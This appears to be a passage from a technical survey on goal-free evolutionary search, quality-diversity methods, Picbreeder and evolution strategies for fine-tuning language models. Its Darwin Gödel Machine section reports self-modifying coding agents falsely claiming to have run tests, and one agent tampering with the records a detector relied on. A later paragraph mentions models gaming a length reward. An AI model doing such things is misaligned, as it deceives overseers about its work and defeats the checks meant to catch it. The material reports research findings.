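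Lehman and Stanley's algorithm, *novelty search*, removes the goal from the score and rewards each candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The usual remedies for greedy search, such as keeping a more varied population, leave the goal in the score.

### Novelty search in a maze

The designer first chooses how to describe a behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to the k most similar behaviours seen so far:

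ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest earlier behaviour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The algorithm looks for these neighbours in the current population and in a permanent archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. It then breeds from the candidates with the highest ρ. It tests candidates against the goal only so that it can stop when one reaches it.

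Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze. They described a robot's behaviour by where it ended up, and measured the difference between two behaviours as the squared distance between their end points. With k = 2, a robot's novelty is the average squared distance from its end point to the two nearest earlier ones. A robot that stops in a familiar dead end, 1 and 2 units from those points, has a novelty of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. One that stops in an unexplored corridor, 10 and 14 units from its nearest points, has a novelty of (100 + 196)/2 = 148.

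The comparison arm scored robots by how close they ended to the goal. This score is deceptive because some dead ends are very close to the goal, and robots that end there score well. A third arm gave robots random scores. All three arms used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

| Score | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
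|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and goal-based search about 56,000. On the hard maze, goal-based search did no better than random selection, succeeding in 3 of 40 runs (a later passage of the paper says 4).

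Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search had a smaller advantage on a harder problem, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, against 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. Its best robot travelled 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best robot from the distance search. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall a long way forwards, and more than 40% of the distance search's runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

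Novelty search does not reward progress towards the goal, but its designer still considers the goal when choosing how to describe each robot's behaviour. Describing a robot by its end point makes the search favour new locations. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots in quite different corridors can be equally far from the goal, so the search treated them as the same and lost useful intermediate designs. The goal-based score was also simple, since it measured distance through the walls. Measuring distance along the corridors would have removed the deception, but the designer would have needed to know the route.

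### Where novelty search fails

Novelty search does badly when there are endless ways to be new without getting closer to something useful. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, and the goal-based search in 2 of 100. Every slightly different direction outside the maze led to a new end point, so selecting for novelty did little to favour robots that could steer around walls.

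Describing each behaviour with many numbers harms novelty search less than giving it an easy way to produce useless variation. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times instead of once, which gave 400 numbers per behaviour, and performance did not fall significantly. They argue that this is because NEAT starts with small networks, which tend to produce simple, orderly behaviours, so the search finds those before the vast number of chaotic ones.

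Surprisingly, novelty search still found solutions even with a very coarse description of the robots' behaviour. When the maze was divided into only 16 squares and all robots in the same square counted as identical, the search took about three times as many evaluations.

### Keeping the best design of each kind

Quality-diversity algorithms put the score back but let each design compete only with similar ones. The standard example is MAP-Elites, the algorithm that found the elbow-walking gait. Mouret and Clune (2015) describe its steps in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites*:

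1. The designer picks a few features, such as weight and length, and divides their ranges into a grid.
2. The algorithm generates some random designs, scores them and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If two designs fall in the same cell, it keeps the better one.
3. It picks a design at random from the filled cells, copies it and changes the copy slightly.
4. It measures the copy's score and features. If the matching cell is empty or holds a worse design, the copy goes in. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
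5. It repeats the last two steps until the computation runs out.

Suppose the designs are toy carts, scored by speed, and the grid has six cells. These invented numbers show the speeds after the random start:

| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 7 | empty |
| Long | 3 | empty | 5 |

The algorithm copies the short, light cart, and the changed copy is long, of medium weight and has a speed of only 2. It is the slowest cart so far, but its cell is empty, so it stays. Later the algorithm copies that slow cart and gets a long, heavy one with a speed of 9, which replaces the cart with a speed of 5. The fastest cart is now a descendant of the slowest. A search that kept only the two fastest carts would have thrown that ancestor away. (Digital organisms in Avida also evolved complex functions through some steps that were harmful at the time.)

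Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on problems that included neural networks and soft robots. It filled the grid with varied designs and also tended to find a better single design than the other search algorithms they tried. One drawback is that the grid grows quickly with the number of features. With ten divisions per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. The designer also has to choose features that separate useful intermediate designs, much as in novelty search.

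MAP-Elites normally makes random changes, but it can use derivatives. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, assume that the designer can calculate the gradient of the score f and of each feature m. With two features, their method changes a design θ to

θ′ = θ + |c₀|∇f + c₁∇m₁ + c₂∇m₂

where c₀, c₁ and c₂ are random numbers. The first gradient term always pushes towards a higher score. The others can push either way along each feature, for example towards a lighter or a heavier cart.

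For example, suppose a cart has two adjustable numbers and one feature, its weight. The gradient of speed is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of weight is (1, 0). With coefficients c₀ = 0.5 and c₁ = −1, the step is (0.3, 0.4) + (−1, 0) = (−0.7, 0.4), which reduces weight by about 0.7 and speed by about 0.1. Plain gradient descent would not take this step, but here it may fill an empty cell for lighter carts. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that their gradient-based methods significantly outperformed earlier quality-diversity algorithms on two standard test problems and a search for images inside an image generator. A search can therefore use gradients and still keep varied designs, provided that the score and the features are both differentiable.

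### An archive of self-modifying agents

Two descendants of this work are POET, which evolves problems together with their solutions, and the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), which evolves AI agents that rewrite their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent examines a record of its failures and changes its own code, while the underlying language model stays the same. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

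Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues also removed each main part of the system in turn. Without the archive, so that each change built on the latest agent, the score reached only 23%. With the archive but the original agent writing all the changes, it reached 39%.

The archive clearly helped, but this comparison overstates the value of diversity itself. A system that always continues from its latest agent cannot return to an earlier one after a bad change, so it lacks selection as well as diversity.

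Zhang and colleagues also reported exploits, including some agents claiming to have run tests they had never run. When the researchers scored agents on avoiding such false claims, one got a perfect score by interfering with the records the detector relied on. Keeping an archive does not prevent this, because an exploit can enter it as easily as a real improvement.

### Breeding pictures on Picbreeder

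Much of the case for searching without a goal comes from Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008 where people bred images. A user saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents. The site then produced 15 more by mutating and combining the parents, and the user chose again. Users could publish what they had bred, and others could continue from any published image.

A small neural network generated each image by calculating the colour of every pixel from the pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre. NEAT mutated these networks, which could include functions that make certain patterns easy to produce. For example, a bell-shaped function of the horizontal coordinate gives the same value on the left and right, which produces a symmetrical pattern.

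Most possible networks produce meaningless blobs, yet users found thousands of interesting images, including skulls, butterflies and cars, often without planning to. In one line of descent, the published images went from a face to an eye, then a frog and finally a car.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of a Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to re-evolve Picbreeder images by setting them as targets. They used NEAT but replaced the human users with a score for how closely each image matched the target. The searches generally failed, even with 30,000 generations. The ancestors of the skull image did not look much like a skull, so a search for skull-like images discarded the kinds of designs that had led to it.

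The targets were images that somebody had already found, out of thousands, and most users had not set out to find them. Finding something interesting is easier than reaching a particular image, so this doesn't show that people could have bred a skull on request either.

A search can keep its goal and still benefit from preserving varied designs. In *Are Quality Diversity Algorithms Better at Generating Stepping Stones than Objective-Based Search?* (2019), Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret used a quality-diversity algorithm to reproduce images that users had bred, still scoring each attempt against the target image. Preserving varied intermediate designs was enough for the algorithm to match the targets far better than a search that kept only the closest matches.

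### The same picture from two different networks

Gradient descent can also reproduce these images. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues used it to test whether the way a network is found affects its internal structure. Training failed on the irregular network that NEAT had evolved for the Picbreeder skull, so they converted it into an equivalent network with regular layers. They then gave a copy of that architecture random weights and trained it to draw the skull.

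The two skulls look the same, but the networks produce them differently. Each network takes pixel coordinates as input, so each neuron's activity across the image also forms a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and the whole network uses only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patchworks, and the left and right sides match only in the final output.

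Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink, and the image usually still looked like a skull. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorted the skull incoherently. They published the full set of results, though the paper shows only selected examples. Two other Picbreeder images, a butterfly and an apple, gave similar results.

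They call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do work that one part could do, such as drawing both sides of the skull, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. Their ideal is a *unified factored representation*, which captures each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They argue that fractured structure could make a network worse at generalising, learning new tasks and producing new ideas.

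We cannot settle this with the theory of simplicity bias, because it concerns what a network computes, not how. These two networks compute almost the same function, and even a simple function can have a disorderly implementation.

### What caused the difference?

Several things besides the absence of a goal could explain the cleaner networks:

- *Human selection.* People tend to like symmetrical images, and may have favoured networks that produced attractive variations. This would select for orderly internal structure at every step.
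- *Architecture and growth.* NEAT starts with small networks and adds parts gradually. The trained network had its full size, and random weights, from the beginning.
- *One target per network.* Nothing in a single picture tells a network that skulls in general are symmetrical or that mouths open. A network trained on many skulls might have more reason to represent such features separately.

Kumar and colleagues discuss all three and think the order of discovery matters most, because symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry and later designs inherited it. Woolley and Stanley's experiment offers some support. When NEAT did reproduce a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, its network had far more neurons and connections than the original, so NEAT alone does not guarantee a compact design. But a larger network isn't necessarily more fractured, and the experiment also removed the human users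 when it added the target.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of architecture in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They kept a bred network's pattern of connections, gave most of the remaining weights new random values and trained them by gradient descent. The result was partly orderly, with many symmetrical patterns, but less clean than the original. The wiring therefore accounts for some of the difference.

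Do and colleagues also started from ordinary dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, retraining after each round. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and became visibly more regular. Three standard ways of removing weights did not increase regularity in this way at the same final size. The best network depth differed from image to image.

To measure orderliness, the researchers changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Their score is the share of weights that pass this test. On all three images, the three standard methods scored zero and the researchers' method scored above zero. A weight that does nothing also passes, so the score can show that a picture stays recognisable after small changes, but not that each weight controls a meaningful feature.

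When Do and colleagues trained a single network to draw three images, the orderly structure disappeared. This suggests that training on more examples doesn't automatically make a network more orderly. But the three images were unrelated, so they are a poor substitute for many skulls, which would share a structure that the network could learn once.

The strongest challenge to the idea that gradient descent is at fault comes from two of the researchers who proposed it, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, and their colleagues. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network alongside the main one. The second network tries to compress each pattern of activity into as few as two numbers and then reconstruct it. The main network minimises

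total error = task error + λ × reconstruction error

so it has an incentive to use patterns that are easy to compress. The second network learns only from the parts it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to irregular patterns instead of pushing the main network to change them.

With this addition, networks trained by gradient descent drew the Picbreeder butterfly using more symmetrical internal patterns. The result depended on the random seed, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Sheppard and colleagues judged the networks by eye. The improvement is not surprising, because the training rewarded regular patterns directly.

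Their arithmetic experiment is better evidence that the change is useful. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. Such networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. With weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Adding the most effective version of the second network cut the median to 8,000 steps, and all eight seeds succeeded. But each step took more computation, and some versions were unreliable. One version succeeded on only one of eight seeds without weight decay.

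Do's and Sheppard's experiments make it unlikely that open-ended search is the only way to get orderly networks. Architecture and an extra term in the objective both help produce them. Nobody has yet varied human selection while holding the rest of Picbreeder fixed and compared the networks' internal structure.

### Does the problem extend to language models?

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may also have fractured structure. GPT-3, for instance, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 got such questions right with every kind of object. GPT-4 may have learned one general method of adding, or enough separate methods to cover the cases people try. Both would produce the same answers on those cases, so the hypothesis is hard to test from behaviour.

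There are also theoretical reasons to expect large models to separate independent features. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers a world made of independent parts. If a network tracks every combination of states, the number of dimensions it needs is the product of the parts' sizes. If it tracks each part separately, the dimensions add instead of multiplying. For ten parts with three dimensions each, that is 3^10 = 59,049 dimensions against 10 × (3 − 1) = 20. Tracking the parts separately loses no information as long as they are independent.

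This is a good reason to use a factored representation, but it concerns a different sense of "factored". Two features can occupy separate directions in a network's activity even if the network computes one of them by several redundant routes. Evidence for separate directions would therefore count more strongly against entanglement than against fracture.

### Replacing Picbreeder's users with AI models

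Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its human users with vision-language models. Most of their runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model saw 100 images from the archive and either continued from one or started afresh. It then chose parents from 15 images at a time and published its favourite after 20 generations. Separate instances of the model rated the published images. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and they repeated every setting with six seeds.

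The experiments varied one setting at a time: how many earlier steps the model could see, how often a random choice replaced the model's own, and how many personalities it used. Another language model wrote up to 1,000 short personality descriptions, and each session used one chosen at random.

The archives were compared on four measures. *Semantic recall* measures how closely the images match 1,824 object names. *Visual coverage* measures how widely the images spread in a space where similar images lie close together, and *semantic coverage* does the same for captions of the images. *Tree balance* measures how evenly the family tree branches.

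| Setting | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choices random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Default (sees one earlier step) | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Sees no earlier steps | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Sees the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 25% random selection steps | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
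| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

With the default setting, the model drew more recognisable objects than random selection did, but its images were hardly more varied. It often published dozens of small variations on one form. Moderate randomness helped, but more made the images less recognisable. Showing the model ten earlier steps gave the lowest recall in the study, 0.079, and several of those runs filled up with near-identical soda cans seen from above. The models that saw the whole session were also told to explain what was new about their image, so their better coverage may not come from memory.

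Adding personalities had the largest effect. With 1,000 of them, visual coverage closed 77% of the gap between random choices and the human archive, and semantic coverage slightly exceeded the human figure. But 10% to 20% of the images in the runs with many personalities were noisy, uninterpretable patterns, which were almost absent from other settings. Varied captions for meaningless images can raise semantic coverage, much as noisy text raised novelty in the TerraLingua simulations. The random baseline suggests the same weakness, since its semantic coverage of 0.692 is close to the 0.730 for people.

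The remaining gap is therefore larger than it appears in the table. Earle and colleagues found that the human images were sharper and more varied, and that people made bolder changes from one published image to the next. For example, the model reached a car through images of a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament, whereas people had reached one through an image of a frog. This is only one pair of examples, and the study had no independent human judges.

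Gemini 3 Pro explored less well than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and more often kept perfecting particular forms. Earle and colleagues did not combine their most successful changes, and they thought most settings were worth running for longer. They also did not try to reproduce the orderly internal structure of the bred networks, although their archives would allow such a comparison.

### Evolution without a fitness function

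Picbreeder has no fixed goal, but its users still choose which images reproduce. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, tried to remove this guidance too. Genesis is a simulated world of evolving agents, each of which incurs a penalty for the length of its genome. The penalty rises with length to the power 1.5, so a genome four times as long incurs eight times the penalty. An automatic control adjusts the harshness of the world to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable. Another mechanism thins out dominant lineages and reintroduces old genotypes when novelty drops.

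In the first experiment, Sharma removed the fitness function, and 7 of 12 runs remained active over 10,000 generations. "Active" meant that at least a tenth of genome changes typically lasted more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the true rate of remaining active could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 82%. In every active run, the agents' complexity levelled off at between 140 and 155 on a compression-based measure. No run was open-ended by Sharma's criterion, which requires complexity to keep rising.

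Genesis is also less free of goals than its description suggests. An agent survives if no other agent beats it on all of several qualities, including energy efficiency and the ability to acquire resources, so Genesis replaces a single score with several. Reintroducing old genotypes may also make genome changes last longer, which would raise the measure of activity. The steep penalty on long genomes may partly explain why complexity stopped rising.

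Sharma next tested whether agents would become more complex if they could alter their surroundings, as beavers do by building dams. In ten runs, agents could release a long-lasting chemical, but incurred a penalty for doing so. In ten control runs, they incurred the same penalty but released nothing. After 50,000 generations, the agents' actions were equally complex in both groups, and the measure of bodily complexity was zero in both. This is a good control because it separates the effect of the chemical from the effect of the penalty. But these agents never came near the earlier ceiling of 140 to 155, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to exceed it.

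A third version protects new types of agent from immediate competition, as NEAT does with new network structures. In this version, genome size and the number of species differed between the real and control runs. Sharma has so far run it with two seeds for 500 generations, which is too little to tell whether the difference lasts.

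## Experiments comparing evolution with gradient methods

A fair comparison of evolution with gradient methods starts both from the same network, has them optimise the same score and allows them similar amounts of computation. Among recent experiments, those that fine-tune language models (train an existing model further on a particular task) come closest to this standard. Their evolutionary method is evolution strategies (ES), which resembles natural evolution less than its name suggests.

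### How evolution strategies estimate a gradient

ES keeps one current design, θ, which is a list of d numbers. At each step it makes N copies and adds random noise to every number in each copy. Copy i becomes θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of d random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. ES scores all the copies and then moves the current design:

θ_new = θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

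Zᵢ is the score of copy i minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and α is the step size. The update moves the design towards the noise added to copies that scored above average and away from the noise added to copies that scored below average. The copies are then discarded.

To see why this estimates a gradient, suppose the noise is small enough that the landscape around θ is a straight slope. The score of a copy is then the score of θ plus, for each parameter, the slope in that parameter times its noise. If we multiply this score by the noise on the first parameter and average over many copies, the terms from the score of θ average to zero because the noise is positive as often as negative. The terms from the other parameters also average to zero because their noise is independent of the first, leaving only the slope in the first parameter, multiplied by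 σ. The same holds for every parameter, so the average update points in the direction of the gradient.

In the earlier two-number problem, the error is (x − 3)² + 4(y − 1)² and the starting point is x = 0, y = 0. Raising x by 0.1 gives an error of 12.41, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 13.61. The same changes to y give 12.24 and 13.84. Dividing the difference in each pair by 0.2 gives slopes of 6 and 8, the same sizes as the derivatives.

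With larger noise, ES follows the slope of a smoothed landscape, where each point's score is the average score of the noisy copies around it. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, point out that this average varies smoothly even where the score itself jumps. ES can therefore train a network on answers scored only as right or wrong.

### The price of many parameters

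The small example needed four evaluations for two parameters. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters would need 14 billion evaluations per step. With random noise, ES can evaluate far fewer copies of the model, but the estimate becomes very inaccurate.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate how inaccurate. They split each update into a part along the gradient, the signal, and a part at right angles to it, the noise. On a straight slope, a copy's Z is equal to its own noise along the gradient, so the signal averages Z², which is 1, and the design moves a distance α in the right direction. In each of the other d − 1 directions, the update averages N unrelated products, which leaves a random error of about α/√N. Adding up d − 1 such errors by Pythagoras's theorem gives

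noise / signal = √((d − 1)/N)

With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the noise in the update is about 15,000 times as large as the signal. The update points 89.996 degrees away from the gradient, and making the noise as small as the signal would take 7 billion copies.

Researchers had good reason to expect evolution strategies (ES) to fail on large networks, but in 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues used ES to train deep networks for control tasks and Atari games. Their scores were comparable to those of reinforcement learning, though ES needed more data. (Accounts of their population size differ: Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440, while others give 10,000.) In the same year, Zhang and colleagues found that ES could approximate ordinary gradient descent on a network of about three million parameters, given a population of thousands or more. Petroski Such and colleagues trained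 networks of up to four million parameters with a genetic algorithm that used only mutation and selection.

Joel Lehman and colleagues showed in 2018 that evolution strategies (ES) can produce networks that are more robust to random changes in their weights than those produced by a gradient method that measures the slope at a single point. The networks they tested had 167,000 parameters. ES maximises the average score of many randomly altered copies of a network, so it would favour, for example, a broad plateau with a score of 8 over a spike with a score of 10 that most of the copies would miss.

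### Thirty copies of a language model

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied ES to all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies of the model per step. The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

Experiments compared evolution strategies (ES) with GRPO, a standard gradient-based method for training language models by reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question, scores them, and converts the scores to Z values much as ES does. It then uses derivatives to make the words of the above-average answers more likely. A right-or-wrong score can't be differentiated, so both methods have to try random variations, GRPO in the answers and ES in the weights. GRPO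 has the advantage that it calculates exactly how each weight affects the probability of each word.

Qiu and colleagues reported that ES beat GRPO on all seven models they tried, often by a wide margin. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with two of the same models and got a different result:

| Countdown accuracy (%) | ES | GRPO |
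|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

ES results for the Llama model were nearly the same in both studies, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in the second study as in the first on both models. Much of ES's original advantage therefore probably came from weak GRPO runs, even though Qiu and colleagues had tuned GRPO separately for each model. Abdi and colleagues ran eight comparisons across four tasks, and GRPO won seven. They describe ES as within three or four points of GRPO, which is true of every comparison except Llama on Countdown.

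The surprising finding that has held up is that evolution strategies (ES) with 30 copies can train a model with billions of parameters roughly as well as a standard gradient method, even though the steps ES takes are almost entirely noise.

Qiu and colleagues also argue that ES is less prone to exploits. They rewarded a model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without checking whether the answers were correct. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to output a few meaningless symbols, unless a penalty kept them close to the original model. Models trained with ES did not do this in any run. They suggest that an exploit usually depends on precise parameter values, so most of the slightly altered copies that ES tests would score badly. That is plausible for fragile exploits, but the network that found the scoring bug in Q\*bert was also trained with ES.

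### Every copy is worse, and the model improves

Dailey and colleagues compared the 30 copies with the parent model they came from. Early in training, some copies scored higher than the parent. Later, all 30 scored lower at almost every step, yet the parent kept improving. They saw this with two 7-billion-parameter models, one learning Sudoku and the other Countdown, and with a 60,000-parameter image classifier. The parent's continued improvement would be impossible if ES worked by finding better copies and moving towards them.

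Dailey and colleagues give three mechanisms. The first is curvature. Once a model has been partly trained, any large random change damages it. They took the Sudoku model at several stages of training and made 300 random changes at each of several sizes. At the start of training, the size of the change hardly affected the average score. By step 500, changes of the size used in training left the model several standard deviations worse than its parent.

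Second, the damage is almost the same for every copy. With billions of random numbers in each noise vector, the vectors have nearly the same length, so the copies land at nearly the same distance from the parent. They differ mostly in whether they happened to go slightly uphill or slightly downhill. When Dailey and colleagues tried the same 300 directions at different sizes, the scores at large and small sizes were usually positively correlated. A copy that does less badly than the others has therefore still moved in a better direction.

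The third mechanism is averaging, which reduces the noise without weakening the signal. It also makes the update much smaller than the changes that produced it. With the paper's settings (noise scale σ = 0.001, learning rate α = 0.0005 and 30 copies), each copy of a 7-billion-parameter model lies about 84 units from its parent, but the update moves the parent by only 7.6. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 120 times as great for the average copy as for the updated model.

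To test how much the averaging matters, Dailey and colleagues replaced it with selection. At each step they took only the best of the 30 copies, shrank its noise to the length of a normal ES update and added it to the parent. The model still improved, which confirms that the ranking of bad copies contains useful information. But it improved clearly less than with the weighted average.

Smaller noise would produce copies that beat their parent, but would slow training. Tiny changes to the weights flip individual answers from right to wrong almost at random, and on 800 problems each flip changes the accuracy by an eighth of a percentage point. If the copies are too similar, these flips hide the real differences between them. The best noise size balances random flips against curvature, and in these experiments it was large enough to make every copy worse than its parent.

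### Why thirty copies can be enough

The same model explains why a small population can work. Dailey and colleagues estimate the average gain from one step as a signal term, which does not depend on the population size N, minus a noise penalty of α²/(2N) times the total curvature. Total curvature is a sum over all directions, and directions that do not affect the score add nothing to it. Billions of irrelevant parameters therefore add noise to the update without reducing its average gain.

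Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal term is worth 0.010 and the penalty is 0.06/N:

| Copies | Signal | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.012 | −0.002 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 300 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.0098 |

Dailey and colleagues found that the gain per step rose with the number of copies in the population and then levelled off, in both the Sudoku model and the image classifier. The gain levelled off at around 30 copies for the Sudoku model, while the updates kept getting shorter. Going from 5 copies to 30 turned a loss into a gain, but a further tenfold increase raised that gain by less than a quarter.

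The paper's equations suggest that the average update still points along the gradient and that the rest is noise with little effect on performance. This is less dramatic than the paper's description of the effect as a paradigm shift and a mechanism different from gradient descent. The more important finding is that large pretrained models tolerate random weight changes that are very large in total, as long as each weight changes only slightly.

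The number of copies needed is not always thirty, either. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained three sizes of the same model with 16 copies and with 64. With 16, training accuracy was 3.5 points lower for the half-billion-parameter model, but only 0.3 points lower for the 3-billion-parameter model. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute much of the variation between studies to the score. A right-or-wrong score often gives two copies the same result, which provides no information for the search, whereas a score that changes with every small shift in probability can work with a single perturbation.

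Training a language model from scratch seems to need far more copies. Sarkar and colleagues made this practical with a method called EGGROLL. Most of a network's weights are in large matrices, and ordinary ES needs a separate random number for every entry in every copy. EGGROLL generates each copy's changes to a matrix by multiplying two thin random matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. This restricts how each copy can vary, but the restrictions differ between copies, so the weighted average of their changes can still alter the matrix in many independent ways. At large population sizes, EGGROLL makes training about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES.

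One experiment used an evolutionary method, with populations of up to 1,048,576, to train a small language model that computes only with whole numbers. Ordinary gradient descent could not have trained this model directly, because whole-number weights have no useful derivatives. The model predicted text slightly better than a network trained by gradient descent (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). But the two networks had different architectures, so the experiment does not show whether the training method or the architecture caused the difference.

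### Similar accuracy, very different weights

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) give the most detailed comparison of what the two methods find. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on four tasks with 200 examples each: Countdown, mathematics problems, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
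|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

With 300 steps, ES was more accurate than GRPO on every task. However, Hoy and colleagues estimate that 300 steps of ES took about 11 times as much computation as GRPO, and 100 steps about 3.7 times as much. The table therefore doesn't show that ES can match GRPO's accuracy with the same amount of computation.

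They then trained the model on the four tasks one after another and measured how far its weights had moved from their original values. For ES they derived a formula. In directions that do not affect the score, an ES update is pure noise, so the weights take a random walk. After T steps, the expected squared distance from the start is

α²Td/N

This formula has no adjustable constants. With the paper's settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d = 4.02 billion), it gives a squared distance of 75.4 per step, and therefore a distance of 86.8 after 100 steps.

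| After training on | ES steps so far | Distance from the formula | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 400 | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO, and a formula that does not depend on the task predicts the ES distance to within 1%. In a separate run of 500 steps, with this model and a Llama model, the squared distance for ES grew linearly, at a rate within 4% of the prediction. GRPO's distance stopped growing after about 50 steps.

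The weight changes from GRPO and ES were also nearly at right angles to each other (the cosine of the angle between them was around 0.0001). GRPO left about 88% of the weights practically unchanged, compared with only 2% to 4% for ES.

One might conclude that the methods had found two unrelated solutions. But when Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions, the mixtures did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. There was no barrier between them, even on the straight line. (Networks trained from different random starts usually have one there, as the experiments on mode connectivity found, but these two started from the same model.)

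The random walk accounts for all of this. Both methods make a similar small, useful change, and ES adds a much larger one that has little effect. By the same formula, two ES runs with different random noise should end up about 123 units apart after 100 steps, further from each other than either is from the GRPO solution. Distance between weights is therefore poor evidence that two searches have found different designs. An experiment by Ba and colleagues provides some support for the claim that most of the ES change has little effect. They undid the weight changes in ES-trained models, starting with the smallest, and accuracy on the task stayed broadly stable until they had undone a large majority of the changes.

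### Does the random walk damage other abilities?

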